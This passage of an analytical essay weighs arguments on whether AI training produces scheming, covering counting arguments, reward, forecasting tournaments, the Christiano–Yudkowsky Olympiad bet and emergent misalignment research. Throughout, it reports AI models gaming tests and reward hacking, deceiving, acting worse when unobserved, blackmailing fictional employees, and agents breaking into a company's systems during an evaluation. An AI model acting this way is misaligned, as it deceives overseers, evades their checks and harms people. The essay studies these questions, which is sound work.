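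Belrose and Pope's example is an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network trained on only 992 problems, but it learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. A method picked at random from all the ways of answering that get those 992 right would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on each of the other problems, so it would get about 5,000 of them right out of nearly 100 million.

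Tom Goldstein and colleagues found that networks can represent bad solutions, ones that fit the training data but fail on new examples. They produced these solutions by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks got nearly all of their training examples right but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many of these bad solutions but ended at a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

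Factors other than the data make training more likely to reach some solutions than others. Researchers call these factors inductive bias. Neural network training seems to favour simple patterns. If dots lie roughly along a line, for example, a network will probably learn the line long before it learns an elaborate curve that fits equally well.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. They are right to reject the strict counting argument, because it has the same form as an argument with a false conclusion, but Carlsmith had already declined to rely on it. They say the looser version fails in the same way, since people once had an equally vague feeling that networks would overfit. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling behind the looser version, but an estimate as low as 0.1% also requires evidence that training avoids schemers.

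### Counting settings instead

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, sided with Belrose and Pope in a 2024 memo. He reported a reply from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments himself. Hubinger agreed that nobody should count functions, meaning complete patterns of answers, but said his arguments were about settings of the weights. Many settings can produce the same function, so the two counts can be very different.

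Suppose a tiny network has 100 on-off switches instead of weights, and adding correctly depends on 20 of them, while the other 80 can be in any position. Then 2⁸⁰ settings add correctly. Memorising uses more switches, so suppose that each way of memorising the training problems and getting the rest wrong fixes 90 switches and leaves 10 free, and that there are a billion such ways. Although they outnumber the correct function by a billion to one, together they account for only about a trillion settings, and the correct function accounts for about a trillion times as many.

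A setting picked at random from those that fit the training problems would almost certainly produce a network that adds correctly. Counting settings can therefore predict that networks generalise, so the comparison with overfitting no longer refutes this way of counting. Turner agrees that settings are far more appropriate to count, and cites some evidence that counting them approximates what training finds.

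Nobody has managed this count for scheming. It would require knowing how much of the space of settings produces schemers in systems that nobody has designed yet. Hubinger concedes that researchers don't understand the space well enough, and Turner thinks that anyone who understood it that well could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of deep learning.

People fall back on rough ideas about what is simple for a network to learn. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that nobody would want the simplest possible goal, perhaps something like "blackness". The commenter added that training wouldn't remove this goal from a capable enough system, which could serve it by scheming and giving the right answers. Belrose and Pope think real networks are biased against scheming. It seems to need long chains of if-then reasoning and a dramatic change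 of behaviour in response to subtle cues, whereas networks tend towards shallower calculations and outputs that change gradually. The commenter replied that an AI powerful enough to worry about can already plan and deceive, so the bias must have allowed that much. Carlsmith guesses that a schemer's extra reasoning counts against it more than its simpler goal counts in its favour, but he isn't confident that either effect is large.

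Experiments help more with the question of whether a system learns the goal its developers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. By a simple count, astronomically many bizarre rules would also have fit the new levels, but the program learned to get the coin.

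The researchers could fix the problem because they could see it. Overfitting is also easy to see, since anyone can test a network on examples it didn't train on. A schemer would pass these tests, because it behaves well while it expects someone to be checking. A sincere model and a schemer could score the same, so the large body of evidence that networks generalise well on tests doesn't distinguish between them. I think this is the biggest weakness in Belrose and Pope's comparison.

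Belrose and Pope also object that the counting argument treats a goal as a component that one could swap out without changing the rest of the machine. They expect networks to learn a collection of habits that particular situations trigger, and people to describe the result as a goal when that is convenient. Suppose hospital software uses a language model to generate plans for an operation, then picks the plan that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the software searched through more plans, Belrose and Pope expect it would find ones that exploit flaws in the rating, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't think it would start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery. Carlsmith also suspects that tangled goals would make scheming less likely. But people's goals are fairly tangled too, and some people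 carry out long deceptions.

### What the word "reward" suggests

Turner has also argued that some of the fear of AI comes from the word "reward". In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, a formula assigns each result a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. Textbooks often describe the program as trying to maximise its reward. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal, and that a clever enough system would tend to take control of the signal itself, which is known as wireheading.

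In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that common training methods don't necessarily make a program want its reward. The reward is a number used to calculate how much to change the program's weights and in which direction. He suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see whether the opposing argument still sounded convincing.

Suppose a developer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The robot then works out what the button does. Turner asks why it would want to press the button, since training has strengthened its habits of dealing with trash but not of thinking about buttons. If the robot cares about clearing up trash, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might make the robot care about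 buttons instead. Similarly, many people know that some drug would be intensely rewarding but don't seek it out.

"Reward" ordinarily means something pleasant that anyone would want more of, and this made the intuition feel like a technical fact. Turner believed it even though he had written his PhD on reinforcement learning, and he says the mistake led him to misdirect thousands of hours into theorems about power-seeking.

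His own argument also had a flaw. He had assumed that a program starts reinforcement learning with no concept of reward, and so has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. This is reasonable for a robot that learns everything by trial and error, but language models first learn to predict an enormous quantity of text, some of it about AI and reward, so they already have the concept. In a follow-up, Turner withdrew this part of the argument and said he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. A model might, for example, pick up the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward and then act it out. Some people think he should concede more. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer, thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods.

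Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that prefers raising its reward to doing its task. He has written down what would prove him wrong. Among other conditions, the system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The evidence so far is limited but fits his view. When Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude rewrote it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

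People sometimes also cite language models' frequent "reward hacking" as evidence against Turner. In most of these cases, a model finds a way to score well that its developers didn't intend, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner points out that a model can do this without caring about the score for its own sake, and that researchers use the same phrase for both the behavior and the motive.

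Knowing the equations was enough to show that a popular inference was invalid, but not to show what goals trained systems would have. Turner's familiarity with one training method also misled him about the next method.

### Amodei's case against neat stories

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei makes a broader complaint about arguments that skip over the details of training. He first rejects the view that AI can't go wrong because its makers train it to follow instructions. AI systems have already deceived people, cheated on tasks and, in experiments, blackmailed fictional employees. He then turns to the view that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. The usual reasoning applies instrumental convergence to training: a model that practises enough tasks where power helps will learn to seek power, and will do the same in the real world.

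He thinks this treats "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. In his view, people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a clean-sounding story can turn out to be wrong. It is especially hard to predict from first principles how a model will apply what it learned in millions of training situations to a new one, and he says the results have repeatedly surprised people.

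He singles out the assumption that a model will have one narrow goal and pursue it by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's research shows that models are messier than this. By learning to predict human writing, a model acquires a wide range of humanlike characters, or personas. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than give the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

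One of his examples gives this account some support. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had decided it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that it should cheat, because this would help them understand the environments. Claude could then cheat without seeing itself as bad. Somebody who thought of the model only as a machine for reaching goals would probably not have tried this.

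Amodei still considers misalignment a real risk, though he denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. His moderate case is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these behaviours will be persistent and coherent, and that some of those will be destructive. As models become more capable, the harm could grow until it threatens humanity. The argument doesn't depend on predicting which behaviour will cause the harm. A model might absorb the plot of science-fiction stories in which AIs rebel. It might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat the other players. It might also have a power-hungry personality.

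This is a weaker claim than the one he criticises, and he has better evidence for it, since models have already shown many of the odd behaviours on a small scale. His argument that such behaviours could lead to a threat to humanity is still conceptual. His claim about people who don't build AI would be more convincing if he had compared their predictions with those of people who do. He relies on intuition himself when discussing the speed of AI progress. He gives reasons for expecting very powerful systems within a few years, including a decade of steady improvement, but he also writes that from inside Anthropic "I can feel the pace of progress".

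### Mowshowitz's reply

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Amodei had attacked a position nobody serious holds. He quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because it makes the argument easier to follow. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks would do just as much damage, and so would one that wanted a hundred things, because power would be useful to any of these AIs.

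This is a good answer to the complaint about a single goal. It works less well if one of the hundred things is respect for what people want, which was Thorstad's point about shutdown. It also doesn't address Amodei's claim that training can teach a model how to act as well as what to aim for. Mowshowitz says that the argument doesn't depend on the AI choosing actions for their results. He thinks an AI that tried to be virtuous or to follow rules would also conclude that it was good to become more powerful, unless its designers had made it rather stupid. I doubt this, since plenty of decent people turn down power.

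Mowshowitz accepts that today's models are psychologically complex, but he thinks the complexity is a way of coping with their limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will "get over it" and act optimally. He says the same happens to people who get extremely good at something. A chess player loses her quirks at the board as she improves, because they make her lose games. But she keeps loving her children, because getting better at chess doesn't require her to stop. Mowshowitz is right if an AI's better character traits are like the quirks, but they may survive a great deal of improvement if they are more like her love for her children. Nobody can yet check which is closer, because the systems he is describing don't exist. Amodei distrusts clean stories like this one, but that doesn't make the prediction false.

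Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's moderate case is obviously true and far too mild. He believes some AIs will certainly become misaligned unless people act wisely to prevent it. The two mostly agree about what current models do, but disagree about how much of it will still be true of much more capable ones.

### Engineering and philosophy

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described this split in a series of blog posts in early 2022. Researchers who take what he called the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or seem likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach start from the most advanced systems they can imagine and use thought experiments, such as one about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers undervalued the philosophy approach, because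 larger systems often do things that smaller ones showed no sign of doing. He also thought those who took the philosophy approach underestimated how far experimental findings carry over to new systems.

The two approaches have since moved closer together. When Steinhardt wrote, the idea of an AI deceiving its developers was mainly a topic for thought experiments, but AI companies now test for it before they release a model. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of these tests that it was being tested, a behaviour that people worried about scheming had warned of. The philosophers' explanations have held up less well than their warnings. When Claude became destructive after cheating, the cause seems to have been something like its view of itself rather than a calculation about power.

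### Grown rather than built

Training an AI model doesn't show its builders how it works, because models are, as Amodei puts it, "grown rather than built". Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying what the numbers inside a network compute and why. They look for patterns of internal activity that appear along with a particular idea, much as neuroscientists record from an animal's brain while showing it pictures. They can then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Amodei says that Anthropic can now identify tens of millions of these patterns, called features, inside Claude. It has also traced some circuits, which are groups of features that work together. One circuit handles questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

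These accounts are fully mechanistic, and they have already helped detect a problem that ordinary tests miss, which is that a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it would believe nobody was evaluating it, it became more misaligned. Its ordinary test results had therefore made it look safer than it was.

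But a list of features and a few circuits falls far short of explaining the whole network. Tracing how a model gets from Dallas to Austin doesn't show what it would do if it had the chance to copy itself to another computer. Amodei claims that interpretability lets researchers deduce "in principle" what a model would do in a situation they can't test. He compares this to opening a watch that is still ticking normally and finding a part that will fail next month. To do the same with a network, researchers would need to know which parts matter, as watchmakers already do with watches. Belrose and Pope dispute the counting argument over whether networks have anything like a separate goal. That is also partly a question for interpretability, and nobody has settled it for the systems people are worried about.

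### Ignorance as an argument

Some people treat this ignorance as a reason to expect a catastrophe. On a web page of common questions about their book, Yudkowsky and Soares address why an AI would steer towards anything other than what it was trained for. Their short answer is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book's case for expecting alien preferences is an analogy with evolution, not a theory that data could contradict. The fact that a network is grown rather than built means that its preferences could be alien, but doesn't show that they are likely to be.

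*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain what goes wrong when people turn ignorance into a probability. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if the line crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if the middle of the line is a random point inside the circle. Similarly, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the process that produces the goals.

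A commenter answered that almost any way of spreading probability over possible AIs will give friendly ones a tiny share, unless one deliberately builds friendliness in. The post's author replied that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce some kind of blob. Yet evolution produces intelligent animals with legs all the time. The author argued that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution produces legs.

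For illustration, the reader put the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in a number with thousands of digits. He guessed that learning from human text would raise the chance to about 20%, and that further training would raise it to perhaps 50%. He said these were just the first numbers that came to mind. But if they are roughly right, the answer depends almost entirely on what training does and very little on counting possible networks, and he agreed that training was what mattered most. The author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how people actually train these systems.

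Ignorance about AI supports arguments about what to do better than it supports predictions about what will happen. A drug regulator can ask a manufacturer for trials of a new pill without believing that the pill will probably kill people. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly complains that AI companies demand definitive proof that their project will destroy the world, when they ought to be showing that it won't. Amodei answers part of this complaint. He says that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs, but he wants stronger evidence before governments impose heavy costs on companies that don't believe in the risk.

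Someone can agree with Stewart about who should provide the evidence and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. But sceptics can't take much comfort from ignorance either, because without an explanation of why a model behaves well, nobody can be sure it will keep doing so once it is much more capable or can tell that the tests are over.

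## Whose expectations about AI have come true?

Nobody can yet look inside a trained model and explain why it behaves well, but people have long predicted what AI would do, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed. Most of the predictions that gave dates and numbers were about how fast AI would improve. Predictions about how AI would behave matter more to the argument over risk, but they are harder to check.

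### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other sources of global risk. The organisers hoped the two groups would learn from each other and move closer to agreement.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then worked in teams with each other, as did experts, and everyone revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to work together, and everyone revised again. In the last stage, each team read the other teams'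 forecasts. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful.

Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes in 2022, so for questions that ran past 2030 the organisers also asked people to predict the other participants' forecasts, and rewarded those who came closest. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the people who did best at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The result might therefore reflect how well they knew each other's views rather than a tendency for better forecasters to worry less.

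These were the median estimates of the risk from AI at the end of the tournament. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and its definition of extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
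| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups were much closer on nuclear war. They also agreed more about what to do than the table suggests. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups together. In their first private forecasts, the superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 6%. The gap later shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still roughly eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger doesn't put much weight even on this narrowing, because news during those months may have moved the experts more than the arguments did. He recalls exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a superforecaster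 answered that this was one random philosopher's opinion, and they made no further progress.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants sought to confirm what they already believed, and that this is easier when embarrassing feedback is far off. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

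Some participants blamed the tournament's format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, wrote an account that Scott Alexander quotes in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought that having 59 questions spread the arguments too thinly. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. He referred that person to Judea Pearl's work on the subject.

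The experts weren't a random sample of AI researchers either. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, but only 9% of the superforecasters had. The gap in the table is therefore partly due to the groups' different social circles. The institute tried again in 2023 with smaller groups and a structured adversarial collaboration.

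The estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. When Karger and his colleagues showed them the known probabilities of several rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. Some of them seem to have chosen the lowest number shown, because when the researchers removed the lowest examples, they chose the next lowest. Nobody had run this test on the experts or superforecasters. People who are used to probabilities would probably change their estimates less, but the public's drop was so large that even a much smaller one would matter.

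### The score in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of progress:

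| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (the MATH test) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading long passages (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters also underestimated training costs. Their median estimate for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Alexander noted in 2023 that a leak had already put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

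The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. They had expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, and it came only in AI, so their AI forecasts don't show that they understood technology better in general.

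Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters, on average, did no better than either of two simple methods: predicting no change, or predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit these methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat predicting that the trend would continue.

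The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on extinction deserve more trust. They sorted people by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each group's forecasts of long-term risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. Karger had expected an unclear result, because people who disagreed strongly about 2100 had made surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years. Someone who expects a flat line and someone who expects an exponential curve may agree about the first few points.

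The experts' advantage, where they had one, was in predicting the speed of AI progress, which accounts for only part of the dispute. Someone can be wrong about when AGI will arrive and still be right about what it would do. When the organisers asked participants after the tournament to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 to 1%, and the experts raised theirs to 6%.

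The tendency to underestimate AI seems to have continued after the surprises of 2022. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent test results suggest that the median expert on the institute's newer panel is substantially underestimating progress.

### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both take the danger from AI seriously, but they have long disagreed about how it would arrive. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, in which AI transforms the economy before anyone builds a system powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky expected more sudden progress. In late 2021 they tried to find an event in the following few years about which they would make different predictions.

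This turned out to be difficult. Yudkowsky named some things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end of the world was close and the money would be of little use. They also looked for a disagreement about something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear one there either.

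Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best high school students in the world get six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than 8% to this happening in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano thought he understood the near future well enough that a gold would surprise him. It would suggest that AI abilities depend on where people decide to put their effort, rather than on slow and smooth improvement in all areas. He said he might then raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

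He also explained why the bet was a poor test. He was guessing about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and the result couldn't show whether extrapolating trends works. The bet also had little to do with whether investment smooths out progress in crowded and profitable areas, which was more central to their disagreement.

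In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result.

To see how much this should change anyone's mind, start with the odds on each man being the better guide. Multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one man gave to the event divided by the probability that the other gave:

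odds after = odds before × (16% / 8%) = odds before × 2

Doubling the odds is one bit of evidence. Someone who started at even odds should move to 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour, which raises the probability that he is the better guide from 50% to 67%. Someone who started at 9:1 in Christiano's favour should move to 9:2, and would still be 82% sure of Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. That is roughly an eighth of a bit, enough to move an even-handed observer from 50% to 52%. Christiano had more to lose than to gain because a forecaster who gives an event a low probability gains little when it doesn't happen.

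This calculation assumes that the forecasts came directly from the two men's theories, but each had thought about the question for a few hours at most. A reader suggested multiplying the odds by something like 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another reader said that most people who work in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If so, ordinary familiarity with the field could explain Yudkowsky's win as well as his theory of intelligence does.

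On the four AI outcomes, the experts in the tournament beat the superforecasters by ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. These multiply to about 65, or six bits, if the four surprises were independent. But language models improved faster than people expected, which probably explains most of the surprise on all four, so the true figure may not be much larger than the ratio for a single question.

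Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a further reason for caution. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. That problem was among the three hardest since 2000, and neither model solved it. The other five were easy or medium by the contest's standards. A Google model had already solved a harder problem than any of those five on an American contest in May, and Google's AlphaProof had solved a harder one still at the 2024 Olympiad. Epoch thought the real achievement was reliability, since the models produced five complete proofs with a single submission for each.

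Epoch was writing for people who had followed AI through the first half of 2025, and someone with the expectations of 2021 could still learn a lot from the gold medals. But the details weaken the bet as a test of sudden progress. If the contest had included the usual two hard problems, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano had said that he wouldn't count a silver against himself at all. AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems the year before, so gold was a small further step. Christiano had also written that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind less, and the models didn't solve that problem.

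### Predictions about behaviour

People worried about AI risk predicted several kinds of bad behaviour before any system was capable of them. Their most successful prediction is probably reward hacking, since language models now often score well in ways their developers didn't intend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, they seemed to do so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

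Models' deception in tests partly bears out the expectations of people worried about scheming. Anthropic found that models recognise tests and behave worse when they think nobody is checking, as those people would have expected. But neither finding shows that a model plans to gain power later. A model trained on a lot of text about exams, inspectors and AI tests might change its behaviour under observation without having such a plan.

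The prediction that AI would resist shutdown is harder to judge. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested rarely failed to stop when asked, but the theorists were mostly talking about far more capable agents, so they can say it is too early to judge their prediction.

A correct prediction is stronger evidence for one side when the other side thought it less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that someone worried about AI gave a 90% chance that models would often exploit their scoring formulas. A sceptic who thinks of AI as a simple tool might have given this 10%, so the outcome favours the worried person's view over hers by nine to one. A sceptic who trains models has seen game-playing programs exploit badly designed scores and might have given it 70%, so the outcome favours the worried person's view over his by only about 1.3 to one. The record of bad behaviour is therefore strong evidence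 against the view that machines only do what their makers intended, but weak evidence against views like Thorstad's. He expects odd behaviour from AI systems but doubts that it leads to an existential catastrophe.

### The argument over human values

Many early warnings about AI featured a machine that carries out an instruction in a way no sane person would want. Current language models handle such examples easily, which seems to favour the sceptics. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a wish-granting device whose owner wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building. The device blows up the building and throws her body clear of it. The difficulty was that the owner cares about many things he forgot to mention. If somebody describes the explosion to a current model and asks whether the son got what he wanted, the model will answer no and explain why.

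In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested, and that they should acknowledge this. As he read their earlier work, they had presented it as a major part of the alignment problem. He said that GPT-4 could now tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that developers could use its judgements to score the behaviour of other systems.

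Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to care. On their account, a model that answers moral questions well was unsurprising and did not refute their view. Barnett said he had anticipated this reply. His point was that people could now consult a model's understanding of what they want and use it in training, which they couldn't do with an understanding they had no way to access.

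Both sides have a case, because the old argument was about two difficulties: writing down what humans want and getting a machine to pursue it. Language models have made the first much less worrying, and Barnett is right that this matters. A reader of the early essays could easily have expected less progress on it. The second difficulty remains. Using one model's judgements to train another also brings back reward hacking, since a capable system may find outcomes that the judging model rates highly but people dislike.

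Barnett and his critics had to argue about what some old essays meant. They could have avoided much of this dispute if somebody had written down in 2007 what a machine would still be unable to do by a given date. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent a long time agreeing on what would count as a gold medal, and nobody now argues about who won.

### An experiment that surprised researchers

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a result they called emergent misalignment. They took well-behaved models and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing computer code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper, lists answers that encouraged users to harm themselves, said that AI should enslave humans,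 or were extremely sexist.

Secure code didn't have this effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither did insecure code presented as educational, so bad code alone wasn't enough to make the models misbehave. What the code implied about the assistant writing it seems to have mattered, since security holes are a sign of malice when slipped into a stranger's program but not when written for a lesson. Similarly, cheating no longer made Claude destructive after Anthropic told it that it was allowed to cheat. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Evans offered the simpler hypothesis that the training rewards malice in one area and does nothing to keep the model decent elsewhere.

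Before publishing, the researchers described the experiment to some people, whom the follow-up study calls experts, and asked them to predict the result. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans said that people in this "little survey" did not expect what happened, and that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted it.

The effect may be smaller than the first reports suggested. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the most dramatic figures came from hand-picked questions, or from prompts that made the answers look more like the training data. The commenter said a cleaner test gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time, but conceded that even 5% might be surprising because the questions had so little to do with the code.

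Both camps can explain the result now that they have seen it. People worried about AI risk can point out that developers trained the model for one thing and unintentionally got another. A sceptic can answer that the model had apparently learned a single concept of a bad character, much like the one in human fiction, and that developers might be able to strengthen its concept of a good one just as easily. Neither camp deserves much credit for its explanation, because nobody gave either one in advance.

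### From today's systems to later ones

Yudkowsky's theory allows for good behaviour from AI systems that are weaker than their makers, and optimists expect it too. When both sides give an observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is one and the observation favours neither side. A well-behaved chatbot therefore can't settle their dispute, but it is evidence against any prediction that today's models would already be fighting their developers at every opportunity.

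Some of the tournament's remaining questions will give clearer results, though mostly about the speed of AI progress. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one.

The extinction forecasts can hardly ever be scored. Humanity's survival to 2100 is only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction as under the experts' 3%, so surviving would barely favour the lower forecast. Alexander similarly argued in 2023 that survival would be very weak evidence of which of two low numbers was right.

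Betley and colleagues' survey suggests a test that takes months instead of decades. Researchers could ask concerned and sceptical people to predict the results of many such experiments before publishing them, then compare their accuracy. If one side consistently did better, that would show it understands how training shapes behaviour, which both sides need for their arguments about later systems. That side would still have to argue that the same understanding holds for a system more capable than its makers.

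## Do people who know more about AI worry more?

Comparing how well people predict the results of experiments would show who understands training, but asking AI experts what they know and how worried they are takes less organising. Concerned people often suspect that sceptics haven't read the arguments, and sceptics often suspect that concerned people don't know much machine learning. A survey that asked about both kinds of knowledge found a little support for each suspicion.

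### Field's survey

Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe). Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

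Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four were machine learning terms, including logistic regression and Markov random fields. The other four were AI safety terms: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that an AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed).

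Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The share was 33% for the alignment problem, 58% for scalable oversight and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Another 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which Field's abstract mistakenly reports as the share who had heard of it.

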